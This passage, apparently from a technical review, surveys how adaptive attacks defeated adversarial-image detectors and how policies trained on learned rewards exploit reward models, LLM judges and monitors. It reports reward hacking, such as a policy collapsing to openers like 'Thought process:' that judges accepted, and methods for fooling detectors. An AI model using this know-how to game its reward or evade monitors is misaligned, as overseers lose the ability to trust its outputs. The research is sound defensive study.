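| Extra "attacked" class in the classifier, MNIST | 98.5% caught | Attack succeeded every time | 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate network that inspects the image, MNIST | 98% accuracy | Attack succeeded every time | About 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Network that inspects an inner layer, CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, with 28% false alarms | Detector defeated | 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Disagreement under dropout, MNIST | 75% caught | Attack succeeded 98% of the time | 2.05 to 3.68 |

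The detector that inspects an inner layer had caught 99% of images made with simpler attacks, so it already looked worse before anyone designed an attack against it. None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge, and on CIFAR-10 the attacked images remained indistinguishable from the originals.

Some detectors relied on real differences between natural and attacked images that were easy to remove. One looked for unusual values in an image's last principal components, the directions in which natural images vary least. Carlini and Wagner found that attacked MNIST digits had such values because the attacks had changed pixels near the image border, which are nearly always zero in natural digits. An attacker can avoid this by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference.

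The detector based on density in the network's features did even worse on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, the attacked image lay in a denser region of familiar examples than the original. On MNIST, however, the density detector forced the attacker to make larger changes, with a distortion of 3.81, at which people begin to notice something odd.

The dropout detector is the one that most resembles an ensemble penalty. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, so running the same image through it 30 times gives 30 slightly different predictions, and the detector flags the image if they vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first joint attack failed, with 60% of the attacked images detected, because the variance changed by orders of magnitude during the search and no constant c could balance it against the other terms in the loss. They then removed the variance from the loss and fixed several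 versions of the network, each with different parts switched off. They searched for an image that every version would assign to the same wrong class, which would leave no variance to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner still considered dropout the most promising of the ten detectors and the only one not completely broken. On CIFAR-10, evading it took five times as much distortion, though the changes remained invisible. But a researcher who had stopped after the first joint attack would have reported that the detector withstood an adaptive attack most of the time.

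Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. In one test, the attacker trained a copy of the extra-class detector on half of the data while the defender trained on the other half. Images that fooled the copy also fooled the defender's version 98% of the time. These images needed only 4% more distortion than the same kind of attack needed against an undefended classifier.

### Attacks that start from foreign images

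These attacks started from images that the classifier was trained to label. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, instead started from images outside the training distribution, including pure noise, and altered them until a CIFAR-10 classifier confidently assigned them to a chosen class. Many detectors at the time flagged an input as out-of-distribution if the classifier's confidence was low. Making the classifier confident was enough to evade such a detector, so the attack's objective needed no extra term for evasion.

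One of these detectors, ODIN, rescales the network's outputs and slightly alters each image to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and foreign inputs. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it caught more than 78% of the images from each foreign set before any attack. When Sehwag and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, ODIN missed between 97.4% and 99.8% of the attacked images from the four sets of real images. It missed only 4.2% of the attacked images that started as noise, but with a different network it missed nearly all of those too.

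A second detector, which relied on a classifier trained to be unsure about foreign inputs, missed at most 47.5% of the attacked foreign images, even when the attack could change them without limit. An unlimited attacker could replace a foreign image with a familiar one, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so the search must have failed to find attacks that exist. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients gave the search no useful direction. The 47.5% is not an upper limit on the miss rate a better search could reach.

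Attackers do not always need access to a model's gradients. Sehwag and colleagues also attacked a commercial content moderation service that returned only its confidence in each category. They estimated gradients by making small changes to the input and observing how the confidence changed. They started from 30 harmless images of digits, clothes and noise, and got the service to classify every image as each of the four objectionable categories, using about 3,000 queries on average.

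Stronger networks later made detectors much better at spotting ordinary foreign images. By 2022, the best were slightly better than people at telling the small photographs of CIFAR-100 from the similar ones in CIFAR-10. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* tested several such detectors on 128 CIFAR-10 images, after changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. The first three detectors in the table use a large vision transformer. The last uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to compare the image with the names of familiar and foreign classes.

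| Detector's score | AUROC before the attack | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.7% | Below 10% |

An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually scored an attacked out-of-distribution image as more familiar than an in-distribution one. Relative Mahalanobis distance was the most robust. It subtracts an image's distance from the in-distribution data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class, so a shift that changes both distances equally has no effect. Averaging several detectors also helped. But the attack used only 30 steps and an arbitrarily chosen step size, so a more careful attack might lower the 71.8% too.

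### Uncertainty under attack in newer work

A 2024 survey by Karunanayake and colleagues found that the vast majority of research still treated out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial attacks as separate problems. One reason to study them together is that an attack on a classifier can make its uncertainty estimate unreliable, even if the attack doesn't target that estimate. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) treats the similarity between an image and each class description as evidence for that class. More total evidence means less uncertainty about whether the image resembles what the model has learned. Attacks with a budget of 1/255 often lowered CLIP's uncertainty below its level on the clean images while also making its answers wrong, although one would expect attacked images to have less evidence behind them.

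A likely reason is that the attack raises the image's similarity to a wrong description, which counts as new evidence. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on attacked images so that its uncertainty rose with difficulty again, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The curves showing this come from attacks that target only the classification, so they are zero-knowledge attacks with respect to the uncertainty.

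Uncertainty estimates can be less reliable on out-of-distribution inputs even without an attacker. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) compared measures across many tasks. They found that measures meant to capture a model's lack of knowledge had limitations on out-of-distribution data, which is where people usually want to use them.

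### A detector that held up fairly well

*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) reports one of the better results against adaptive attacks. Its detector is for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to the representation it receives. An attacked image's representation starts close to those of one class and ends up among those of another, so its corrections should differ from a clean image's at some point in the network. The detector records the size of each correction and its angle to a fixed direction, and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) uses these measurements to classify images as clean or attacked. Karkar and colleagues also trained some networks to make the smallest corrections that still solved the task, which makes the paths of clean images through the network more alike.

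The detector caught nearly all the images that fooled the classifier when the attacks weren't designed to evade it. Karkar and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. The first attacker could see only whether the detector raised an alarm, and had 10,000 evaluations to alter a detected image until it passed. It succeeded with 6.8% of the images. The second attacker knew which features the detector used, looked for feature values that would pass, and then tried to make an image that had those values and still fooled the classifier. It succeeded with 14%. Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection falls to 85% at worst, but this applies only to the network with small corrections. On an ordinary network, the attacker who saw only alarms succeeded with 16.5% of the images.

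This detector did much better than the 2017 detectors, but the attacks on it were not very strong. A random forest has no gradient, so neither attack could use gradient descent on the detector's score. The better-informed attacker also chose one set of features that would pass the detector and then searched for an image to match, although many other sets would have passed. A stronger attacker could train a smooth imitation of the forest and minimize the classifier's and the imitation's losses together, as Carlini and Wagner did with their combined functions. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the dropout detector also left most images detected. The random forest detector might survive a better attack, but these experiments give little reason to expect it. Even a 14% success rate is enough for an attacker who is free to choose the image.

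The same experiments show that weaker tests can mislead. A competing detector, based on statistics of natural images, reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a standard suite of attacks when it had trained on examples from that suite. When it had trained only on the fast gradient sign method, its accuracy on the suite was 52%, against 50% for guessing. An attacker could therefore evade the detector without knowing anything about it, by using a method that its developers had not trained it on.

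### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr offers a quicker way to evaluate a defence than waiting for someone to invent a stronger attack. He proves that a detector robust to perturbations of a given size would also give us a classifier robust to perturbations half that size.

Suppose that a classifier with a detector is robust on an image x at distance ε, meaning that it accepts x and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. We can use it to build a new classifier that never rejects anything. If the detector accepts an image z, the new classifier gives z the original classifier's label. If the detector rejects z, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and gives z the original classifier's label for that image.

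If an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to z, the search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and so within ε of x, which means that its label is correct if the detector accepts it. The new classifier is therefore robust on x at distance ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

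The reverse also holds. Take a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, and reject any image if the classifier gives a different label to some other image within ε/2 of it. Suppose some image z within ε of x is accepted with a wrong label. Then every image within ε/2 of z has that same wrong label, including the midpoint between x and z. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so no such z exists.

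Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. For Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, one of the 12, the reported results imply at least 81% accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by up to 20/255, and therefore a classifier with at least 81% accuracy at 10/255. The best classifier at that distance reached 59%. Another detector implied 75% accuracy where the best classifier had 30%. One paper reported good results on MNIST with a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can often replace one digit with another without exceeding the budget.

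The check also applies to the 2023 detector. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 0.03 (about 8/255), Karkar and colleagues' network misclassified 6.5% of clean images, and their detector wrongly flagged 2% and missed 0.6% of successful attacks by a strong method not designed to evade it. Even if these errors never overlap, accuracy with detection is about 91%, which implies that a classifier could reach 91% accuracy against changes of about 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%. The results against attacks not designed to evade the detector therefore probably overstate its worst-case performance, which is consistent with the results of the adaptive attacks.

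The implied classifier would be impractically slow because it has to search every image in a neighbourhood, and a slow but robust classifier might be easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr argues that this possibility is unlikely to make the claims about detectors credible, because the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and lack of data seems to limit robust classification more than lack of computation does. For certified defences, whose robustness is proved mathematically, the results are close to the predicted match. The best classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and the best detector reached 37% at 8/255.

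These results show that robust detection is about as hard as robust classification, not that it is impossible. The theorem covers only images near a familiar one that has a correct label, so it does not apply to attacks that start from house numbers or noise. It also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which rules out, for example, measuring an attack by the size of a sticker placed on the image.

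### Confidence far from the data

For inputs far from any familiar example, there is a result about what networks do without any attack. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, study networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. If you start at an input x and keep multiplying it by a larger number a, you eventually enter a region that you never leave. From then on, the output for class k is

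f_k(ax) = a · (v_k · x) + b_k,

where v_k and b_k are constants for that region. The class with the largest slope v_k · x pulls ahead of the others without limit, so its probability approaches 1. With two classes whose slopes differ by 0.2 and whose offsets are equal, the network's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2a)), which is 88% at a = 10 and 99.995% at a = 50.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights v_k in any region, which almost any trained network should satisfy. The result then holds for almost every starting input. Dividing the outputs by a temperature, as ODIN does, only postpones the effect. Networks built from radial basis functions behave differently because each unit responds only near one training example. Far from all the training examples, every output goes to zero and the classes become equally likely.

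Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem requires unbounded inputs, whereas pixel values are bounded. It therefore doesn't prove that any actual image gets a confident wrong answer, though they did find such images by searching near random noise. The theorem also concerns detectors that rely on the network's confidence. For detectors that measure distance in feature space, the distance can still grow along the same path, since a ReLU network's features usually grow too. These detectors are weak for a different reason, because an attacker can move an out-of-distribution image's features towards those of in-distribution images.

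### When detection can be learned at all

Training data for a detector usually contain only familiar inputs, so they don't show what foreign inputs will be like. Suppose that 10% of familiar inputs fall in some region. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the detector should reject inputs in that region when 90% of foreign inputs also fall there, but accept them when only 1% do. The familiar data are the same in both cases, so no amount of them can determine which rule is right.

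Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when detection is learnable in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense, meaning that an algorithm can get close to the best achievable error given enough data. They find a necessary condition for learnability and prove that detection is not learnable in several scenarios. They also note that some assumptions behind these impossibility theorems may fail in practice, and they give theoretical support for some existing detectors.

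Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that part of the pessimism about OOD detection comes from a strict definition, uniform learnability, which requires one amount of data to be enough for every problem in the class under study. If the amount may depend on the problem, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper gives algorithms for those cases. However, developers may not know how much data their own problem needs.

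Learnability in this sense is weaker than robustness because it concerns average error on foreign inputs drawn from some distribution, whereas an attacker picks the input after inspecting the detector. A learnable detector could have low error on every foreign dataset its developers think to try and still miss an image that differs from one of theirs by 1/255 per pixel.

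## Whether a policy in training searches as an attacker does

The attackers who broke the image detectors did so deliberately. They wrote an objective that rewarded both causing a misclassification and evading the detector, then followed its gradient to an image that did both. Nobody writes such an objective when training a policy on a penalized reward. If training seldom reaches the inputs that attackers find, the results from image classification are too pessimistic a guide to reward learning.

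### Learning from scores alone

Carlini and Wagner's attack needs to know how the detector's score responds to each pixel. Policy training needs only the score. The usual update changes the policy's weights in the direction

(s(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x),

averaged over sampled outputs, where s is the penalized score and b is a baseline, such as the mean score for the prompt. The only derivative here is that of the policy's own log-probability. The detector contributes a number, which could equally come from a fixed rule or a person.

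Policy-gradient training optimizes the combined score of the reward model and detector without differentiating through either. It multiplies each sampled output's penalized score by the gradient of that output's log-probability under the policy, and the average of this product equals the gradient of the expected penalized score. Karkar and colleagues' random forest blocked ordinary gradient attacks because it has no gradient, but that would not stop a policy from learning to exploit it.

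A policy learns only from outputs it samples, and it can make fewer small changes to text than an attacker can make to an image. Thousands of invisible pixel changes can add up to a large effect, while changing even one word is visible. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) report in *AdvJudge-Zero* that gradient-based attacks on language models produce strings with a perplexity of 10⁶ to 10⁸, which a real policy would never sample. At a perplexity of one million, even a seven-token string has a probability of about e⁻⁹⁷.

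But Li and colleagues also found fluent strings that made language model judges accept wrong answers. These strings were up to seven tokens long, with perplexities between 1 and 100. A seven-token string with a perplexity of 10 has a log-probability of −16 nats, which is high enough for reinforcement learning to find it.

Training can also reach very rare outputs in stages. Suppose an overrated style combines 20 habits, each appearing independently in a tenth of the reference policy's outputs. All 20 appear together once in 10²⁰ outputs, so best-of-n sampling would almost never find the combination. But if each habit raises the penalized score by itself, training makes them all common, and the policy ends up at a KL divergence of 46 nats from where it started. The policy gets stuck only if the intermediate steps lower the score.

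### Many queries, and a reward for each success

A training run of 1,000 updates with 1,024 outputs each queries the detector about a million times, compared with about 3,000 queries per image in Sehwag and colleagues' attack. If one output in 100,000 is a joint failure, a batch of 512 samples contains one about 0.5% of the time, but a million samples contain about ten. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this for surrogates, learned models that stand in for expensive experiments. If a surrogate scores a fraction p of candidates far too high, the probability that the best-scoring of N candidates is one of them can be on the order of Np, up to 1.

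The policy then reinforces what it finds. In an idealized form of training, each update multiplies an output's probability by exp(η · s), where η is the step size, and rescales the total to one. Suppose that a joint failure has a probability of one in 10,000 and scores 2 points more than everything else. With η = 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of e^0.2 per update, and it makes up half of all outputs after 46 updates. After t updates, the policy is

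π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(ηt · s(x, y)),

which is the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(ηt). Training for longer therefore has the same effect as lowering β, unless a KL penalty or an early stop intervenes. Real updates work from samples, so a failure can stay dormant until the policy first produces it or something similar.

An attacker has an easier goal than a policy in one respect, because a single image that gets past the detector counts as a success. Training optimizes a policy's average score over many prompts, so a trick that works on only one prompt barely raises the score. Training therefore selects for tricks that work across prompts. Whether such tricks exist depends on the reward model and the detector.

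### Budgets and intent

Image attackers usually limit how far each pixel may move, which keeps the attacked image close to one with a known label. A KL budget sets no such limit. With a budget of 5 nats, a policy can restrict itself to any set of outputs that the reference policy produces about 1 time in 150, however little they resemble good answers. In this respect, policy training is closer to the attacks that started from noise or foreign images. Tramèr's theorem does not cover such attacks, so it gives no reason to think that detecting bad text must be as hard as robust image classification.

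The objectives also differ. An attacker's objective requires a wrong answer, whereas a policy's objective is only the penalized score, which real improvements also raise. This probably explains why true reward rises early in most overoptimization experiments. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) separates a system's ability to exploit a helper model from its incentive to do so. It rates reinforcement learning on a learned reward as medium on ability and high on incentive, and imitation learning as medium on ability and low on incentive. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the distinction is useful. The incentive comes from the update rule, which reinforces outputs that the reward model overrates and the detector misses, whether or not the policy represents the detector.

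### Policies that found their judge's errors

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a universal trick by accident while training a policy on reasoning questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge comparing each answer to a reference solution. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became only openers, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

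The same openers worked on other questions and with other judges, though unevenly. On one set of general questions, "Thought process:" passed as a correct answer 67% of the time with the original judge, 73% with LLaMA3-70B, 29% with GPT-4o and 0.5% with Claude 4. The policy's KL divergence surged during the collapse, so monitoring it would have revealed the problem.

Results from Li and colleagues allow a more direct comparison between attack and training. For every test question in two sets of maths problems, the judge Qwen3-30B accepted at least one of their attack strings in place of an answer. They then trained policies against this judge without showing the policies any of the strings. The policies collapsed into exploiting the judge's errors in 5 of 10 runs on one set and 3 of 10 on the other. With a judge hardened against such strings, none of 20 runs collapsed. Ordinary training thus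 exposed the weakness less reliably than a deliberate search did, though longer runs might have exposed it more often.

These judges had no detector attached. For policies trained against a learned model and an uncertainty penalty together, the longest record comes from robotics.

### MOPO and the condition behind its guarantee

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on a fixed record of past behaviour, such as logs of a robot's movements. In the model-based version, developers fit a dynamics model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then train the policy on its predictions. The dynamics model is unreliable where the record contains little data, and the policy can earn rewards there that it wouldn't receive in the real environment.

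Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty for the model's uncertainty:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where s is now a state and a is an action. They prove a guarantee on the condition that u is admissible, meaning that u(s, a) is at least as large as the dynamics model's error for every state and action.

The proof is short. Let J(π) be the true return of a policy (its total reward, with later rewards discounted), Ĵ(π) its return inside the model, and U(π) the discounted total of u along its path in the model. If u is admissible and λ is large enough, Ĵ(π) and J(π) differ by at most λU(π). MOPO looks for the policy π̂ that maximizes Ĵ − λU, so for any other policy π,

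J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − λU(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − λU(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π).

The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy whose path the model predicts well. This holds however strongly the policy is optimized, because admissibility covers every state and action the policy could reach. The equivalent in reward learning would be a detector whose penalty is at least as large as the reward model's overestimate on every possible output. This condition assumes that there are no joint failures, which are the problem developers face.

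Admissible penalties may also have to be severe. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99, the future can be worth up to 100 points. A model that misplaces 1% of the probability of the next state can then misjudge an action by about a point, which is the most a single step can earn. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the MOPO paper gives no specific penalty that is provably correct, and suggests that such a penalty would need to be about as large as the largest possible return wherever there are no data. A penalty that large would almost entirely prevent the policy from leaving the data.

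In practice, Yu and colleagues trained several dynamics models and set u to the largest spread that any of them predicted for the next state. They acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. On D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOPO beat the unpenalized method it builds on in 11 of 12 settings. In the twelfth, a one-legged hopper with partly expert data, the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24, while imitating the data scored 112. The penalized reward remains the standard method, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it in the same form.

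### How well the penalties track the error

A simulator can replay any step, so researchers can measure the dynamics model's error exactly. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) used these measurements to compare penalties on two kinds of data. The first came from ordinary policies that had not produced the training data. To get the second, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and kept the five whose predicted return most exceeded their real return. The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and true error for two simulated robots.

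| Penalty | HalfCheetah, ordinary policies | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, ordinary policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's largest predicted spread | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On the steps that exploiting policies took, the penalties became much less informative in HalfCheetah but remained informative in Hopper. These policies had trained without any penalty, so this was what the image literature calls a zero-knowledge attack. Policies that also optimized against the penalty could have lowered the correlations further.

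Lu and colleagues also tested the penalties as detectors of the worst 1% of errors. The ensemble's standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of only 0.25, so about three quarters of its alarms were false, averaged over thresholds. It was worse at detecting steps far from the data than errors. That may be an advantage, since a model can be accurate on unfamiliar steps that a novelty penalty would rule out.

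Lu and colleagues raised MOPO's average score from 34 to 65 by tuning the type and weight of the penalty, the number of models and the length of the practice runs for each dataset. The best penalty weight, λ, ranged from 0.2 to 39, partly because the penalties have different scales. This tuning requires true scores, which are scarce in reward learning.

### The edge-of-reach problem

If the penalties work by correcting errors in the dynamics model, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator. The uncertainty then falls to zero, so every method that penalizes it reduces to the same unpenalized procedure. On Hopper with partly expert data, the score fell from 112.6 to 6.1. Scores fell by more than 80% on five of nine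 datasets, though HalfCheetah mostly kept its performance.

The cause was a second learned function, the value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state and action. Training updates it by

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's action there, and γ is the discount factor. To keep prediction errors from piling up, developers cut practice runs short, often after a few steps. Some states can then appear only at the very end of a run. The update uses their values as targets but never corrects them, so an accidental overestimate persists. With γ = 0.99, about 90% of it carries back to states ten steps earlier. The policy then heads for these edge-of-reach states, because nothing else promises as much.

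In a simple two-dimensional world, Sims and colleagues completely solved the problem by supplying the correct values at edge-of-reach states only, which affected 0.4% of states. On the benchmark, the estimated values exploded while the rewards that the policy collected in the learned model stayed realistic, so errors in predicted rewards could not be the cause. They conclude that earlier penalties had worked mostly by accident, because uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. Their own method takes the minimum over an ensemble of value functions. On the same Hopper data, it scored 110.1 with the learned model and 107.2 with the true one.

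They point out that the dynamics models for these benchmarks are very accurate, so model errors may matter more elsewhere. The fault doesn't apply to best-of-n or GRPO, which use no value function. Still, these policies found a tiny set of wrong values without anyone directing them there. For four years, a penalty also raised benchmark scores while researchers misunderstood why, so higher scores are weak evidence that a penalty works for the reason proposed.

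### Designs that fool a learned objective

In offline design optimization, the search is an attack in all but name. Researchers have a set of designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, with a measured score for each. They train a network f to predict the score and then improve a design x by gradient ascent,

x ← x + η · ∇f(x),

with no limit on how far x may move. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, observe that it is easy to find designs that "fool" the network this way. They call the likeness to adversarial examples superficial, because the usual cure of making the network smoother may fail when the true objective is not smooth.

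Their conservative objective models build the pessimism into the network instead of subtracting a separate penalty. During training, they repeatedly run 50 steps of gradient ascent from recorded designs and add a term to the prediction loss:

α · (average prediction on the designs found − average prediction on recorded designs).

Minimizing this lowers the predictions for designs the search reaches and raises them on real data. For a large enough α, and under assumptions that include a very wide network, the average prediction for the designs found is no higher than their average true score, though individual designs can still be overrated. The guarantee also depends on the length of the search, so Trabucco and colleagues use the same 50 steps to produce their final designs.

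They tested the method on seven tasks. The table gives the rescaled scores of the best and the median of 128 proposed designs, averaged over the tasks.

| Objective for gradient ascent | Best of 128 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.750 | 0.464 |
| Minimum of an ensemble | 0.829 | 0.529 |
| Mean of an ensemble | 0.852 | 0.528 |
| Conservative model | 0.985 | 0.590 |

As in several of the language model experiments, taking the ensemble's minimum was no better than taking its mean. With an ordinary network, designs improved at first, then got worse with further steps, while the conservative model's designs stayed good. On some tasks, though, the conservative model's caution led to worse designs. For superconductors, its median design scored 0.386, against 0.476 for the single network.

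The dependence on the search remains in later work. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) still warns of "objective (or reward) hacking" in regions where the network extrapolates. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) concludes that methods of this kind succeed only if the learned model is reliable on the solutions the optimizer visits.

Ma and Zhao argue that testing a surrogate takes far fewer checks if developers check its top picks rather than random candidates. Suppose developers want 95% confidence that the surrogate's top pick from 1,000 candidates is badly overrated at most 5% of the time. If they check random candidates, they must show that fewer than one in 20,000 is badly overrated, which takes about 60,000 checks without a failure. If they instead check only the surrogate's top pick from each of a series of fresh pools, 59 checks without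 a failure are enough. The result no longer holds once the surrogate or the supply of candidates changes. In reward learning, the policy changes with every update, so such an audit would cover only one version of it.

### Whether a monitor is just more reward

A more general argument applies whether or not the policy searches as an attacker does. When developers attach a monitor to a reward model, the policy still receives one number per output, and its update would be the same if a single network had produced that number. The reward model and monitor together are therefore a new reward function. If its highest-scoring outputs are not the ones the designers want, stronger optimization leads to the wrong outputs. Adding a second monitor to catch outputs that the first misses produces another reward function, to which the same argument applies.

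Training also provides more information about the combined score than about true reward. Developers can compute the exact combined score for as many of the policy's outputs as their budget allows, but information about true reward comes from labels, which are scarce. During a long run, training keeps adapting the policy to the detector's mistakes, while the detector learns nothing more about quality unless someone supplies new labels.

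Monitors can still be useful. MOPO's penalized reward is also a new reward function, but it is safe to optimize without limit if the penalty is admissible. If the penalty is imperfect, developers can still be safe if they stop training before the policy reaches the remaining cases where the reward and the penalty both fail.

The argument also doesn't apply to a monitor whose output never enters the reward. Training then doesn't reinforce the policy for evading the monitor, although the monitor can still miss an output for the same reason that the reward model overrates it. Developers reintroduce some selection for evasion if they discard the runs that raise an alarm and start again. If every run ends in reward hacking and the monitor misses it in 5% of runs, a team that restarts after each alarm has a 40% chance of accepting a hacked policy within ten runs.

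## Hardening reward models and detectors

Developers can use adversarial training to correct the mistakes of a reward model or detector before a policy finds them. For a reward model, they search for outputs it overrates, label them as bad, retrain on the enlarged dataset, and repeat until they find no more. Adversarial training is also the standard way to make image classifiers harder to fool.

If joint failures become a hundred times rarer, a policy that produces only joint failures is only 4.6 nats further from the reference policy in KL divergence. The search for failures also has to find the kinds that the policy would find.

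### A policy trained to fool a reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe a loop called Adv-RM, developed mainly at the chip company NVIDIA. The search uses reinforcement learning. An adversarial policy trains against two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂, with both sets of scores rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The objective is

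maximize E[R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)], subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x),

where T(x) is the target's average score for the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. An output below the threshold always earns less than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12, so once an output passes the threshold, a low score from the second model matters far more than a higher score from the target. They then keep only outputs for which R₁ − λR₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers.

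With λ = 10, an output gets 31 if the target model scores it at 1 and the second model scores it at −3, but −27 if both models overrate it at 3. The search therefore moves away from errors that both models make. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a bad output if all the reward models rate it highly.

The attacks targeted three large reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. An attack succeeded if the target scored the adversarial answer higher than the other answer but a judge preferred the other one. The human judges saw 50 pairs per method and did not know which method had produced them. The last column gives the success rate of a policy trained for too long on the target's score.

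| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Ordinary overoptimization, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to answers without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

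In a synthetic setting, the 70-billion-parameter model served as the gold reward, and the targets were 8-billion-parameter models trained on its labels. Adv-RM succeeded on 99% of training prompts. Ordinary overoptimization succeeded on 8%, even with three times the number of training steps that gave the best result. The overoptimized policy's answers were often still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. A deliberate search can evidently expose failures that policy training has not yet reached. These may differ from the failures it would eventually reach, because ordinary training does not reward a policy for finding outputs that a second model scores low.

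Bukharin and colleagues also used the synthetic setting to test whether disagreement between two reward models indicates an answer's quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on the starting policy's ordinary answers and −0.70 on the adversarial answers. They conclude that very high disagreement is a useful warning, while a penalty on ordinary levels of disagreement mostly adds noise to training. The −0.70 correlation may not hold for a policy that trains on a penalized reward and keeps disagreement low, because the search selected the adversarial answers for a low score from one model.

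### Retraining on the failures

To harden a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial answer with an above-average ordinary answer and labeled the ordinary one as preferred, without checking the label. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the human preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made the resulting policies worse, probably because the adversarial answers were too similar.

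Policies trained against the hardened reward model stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. In the synthetic setting, the best gold score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later decline. These were short runs, since ordinary training on real preferences peaked after about 80 steps. The gain is measured in steps, which do not convert directly into nats.

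The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Each of the two rounds added 192 hours for the adversarial policy and 32 for a new reward model.

### Training a detector against an evasive policy

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model frozen and harden a detector instead. The detector, which they call the auditor, is a small network that reads the reward model's last hidden state and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. A second policy, the hacker, trains to maximize

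r(x, y) + λ · log A(x, y),

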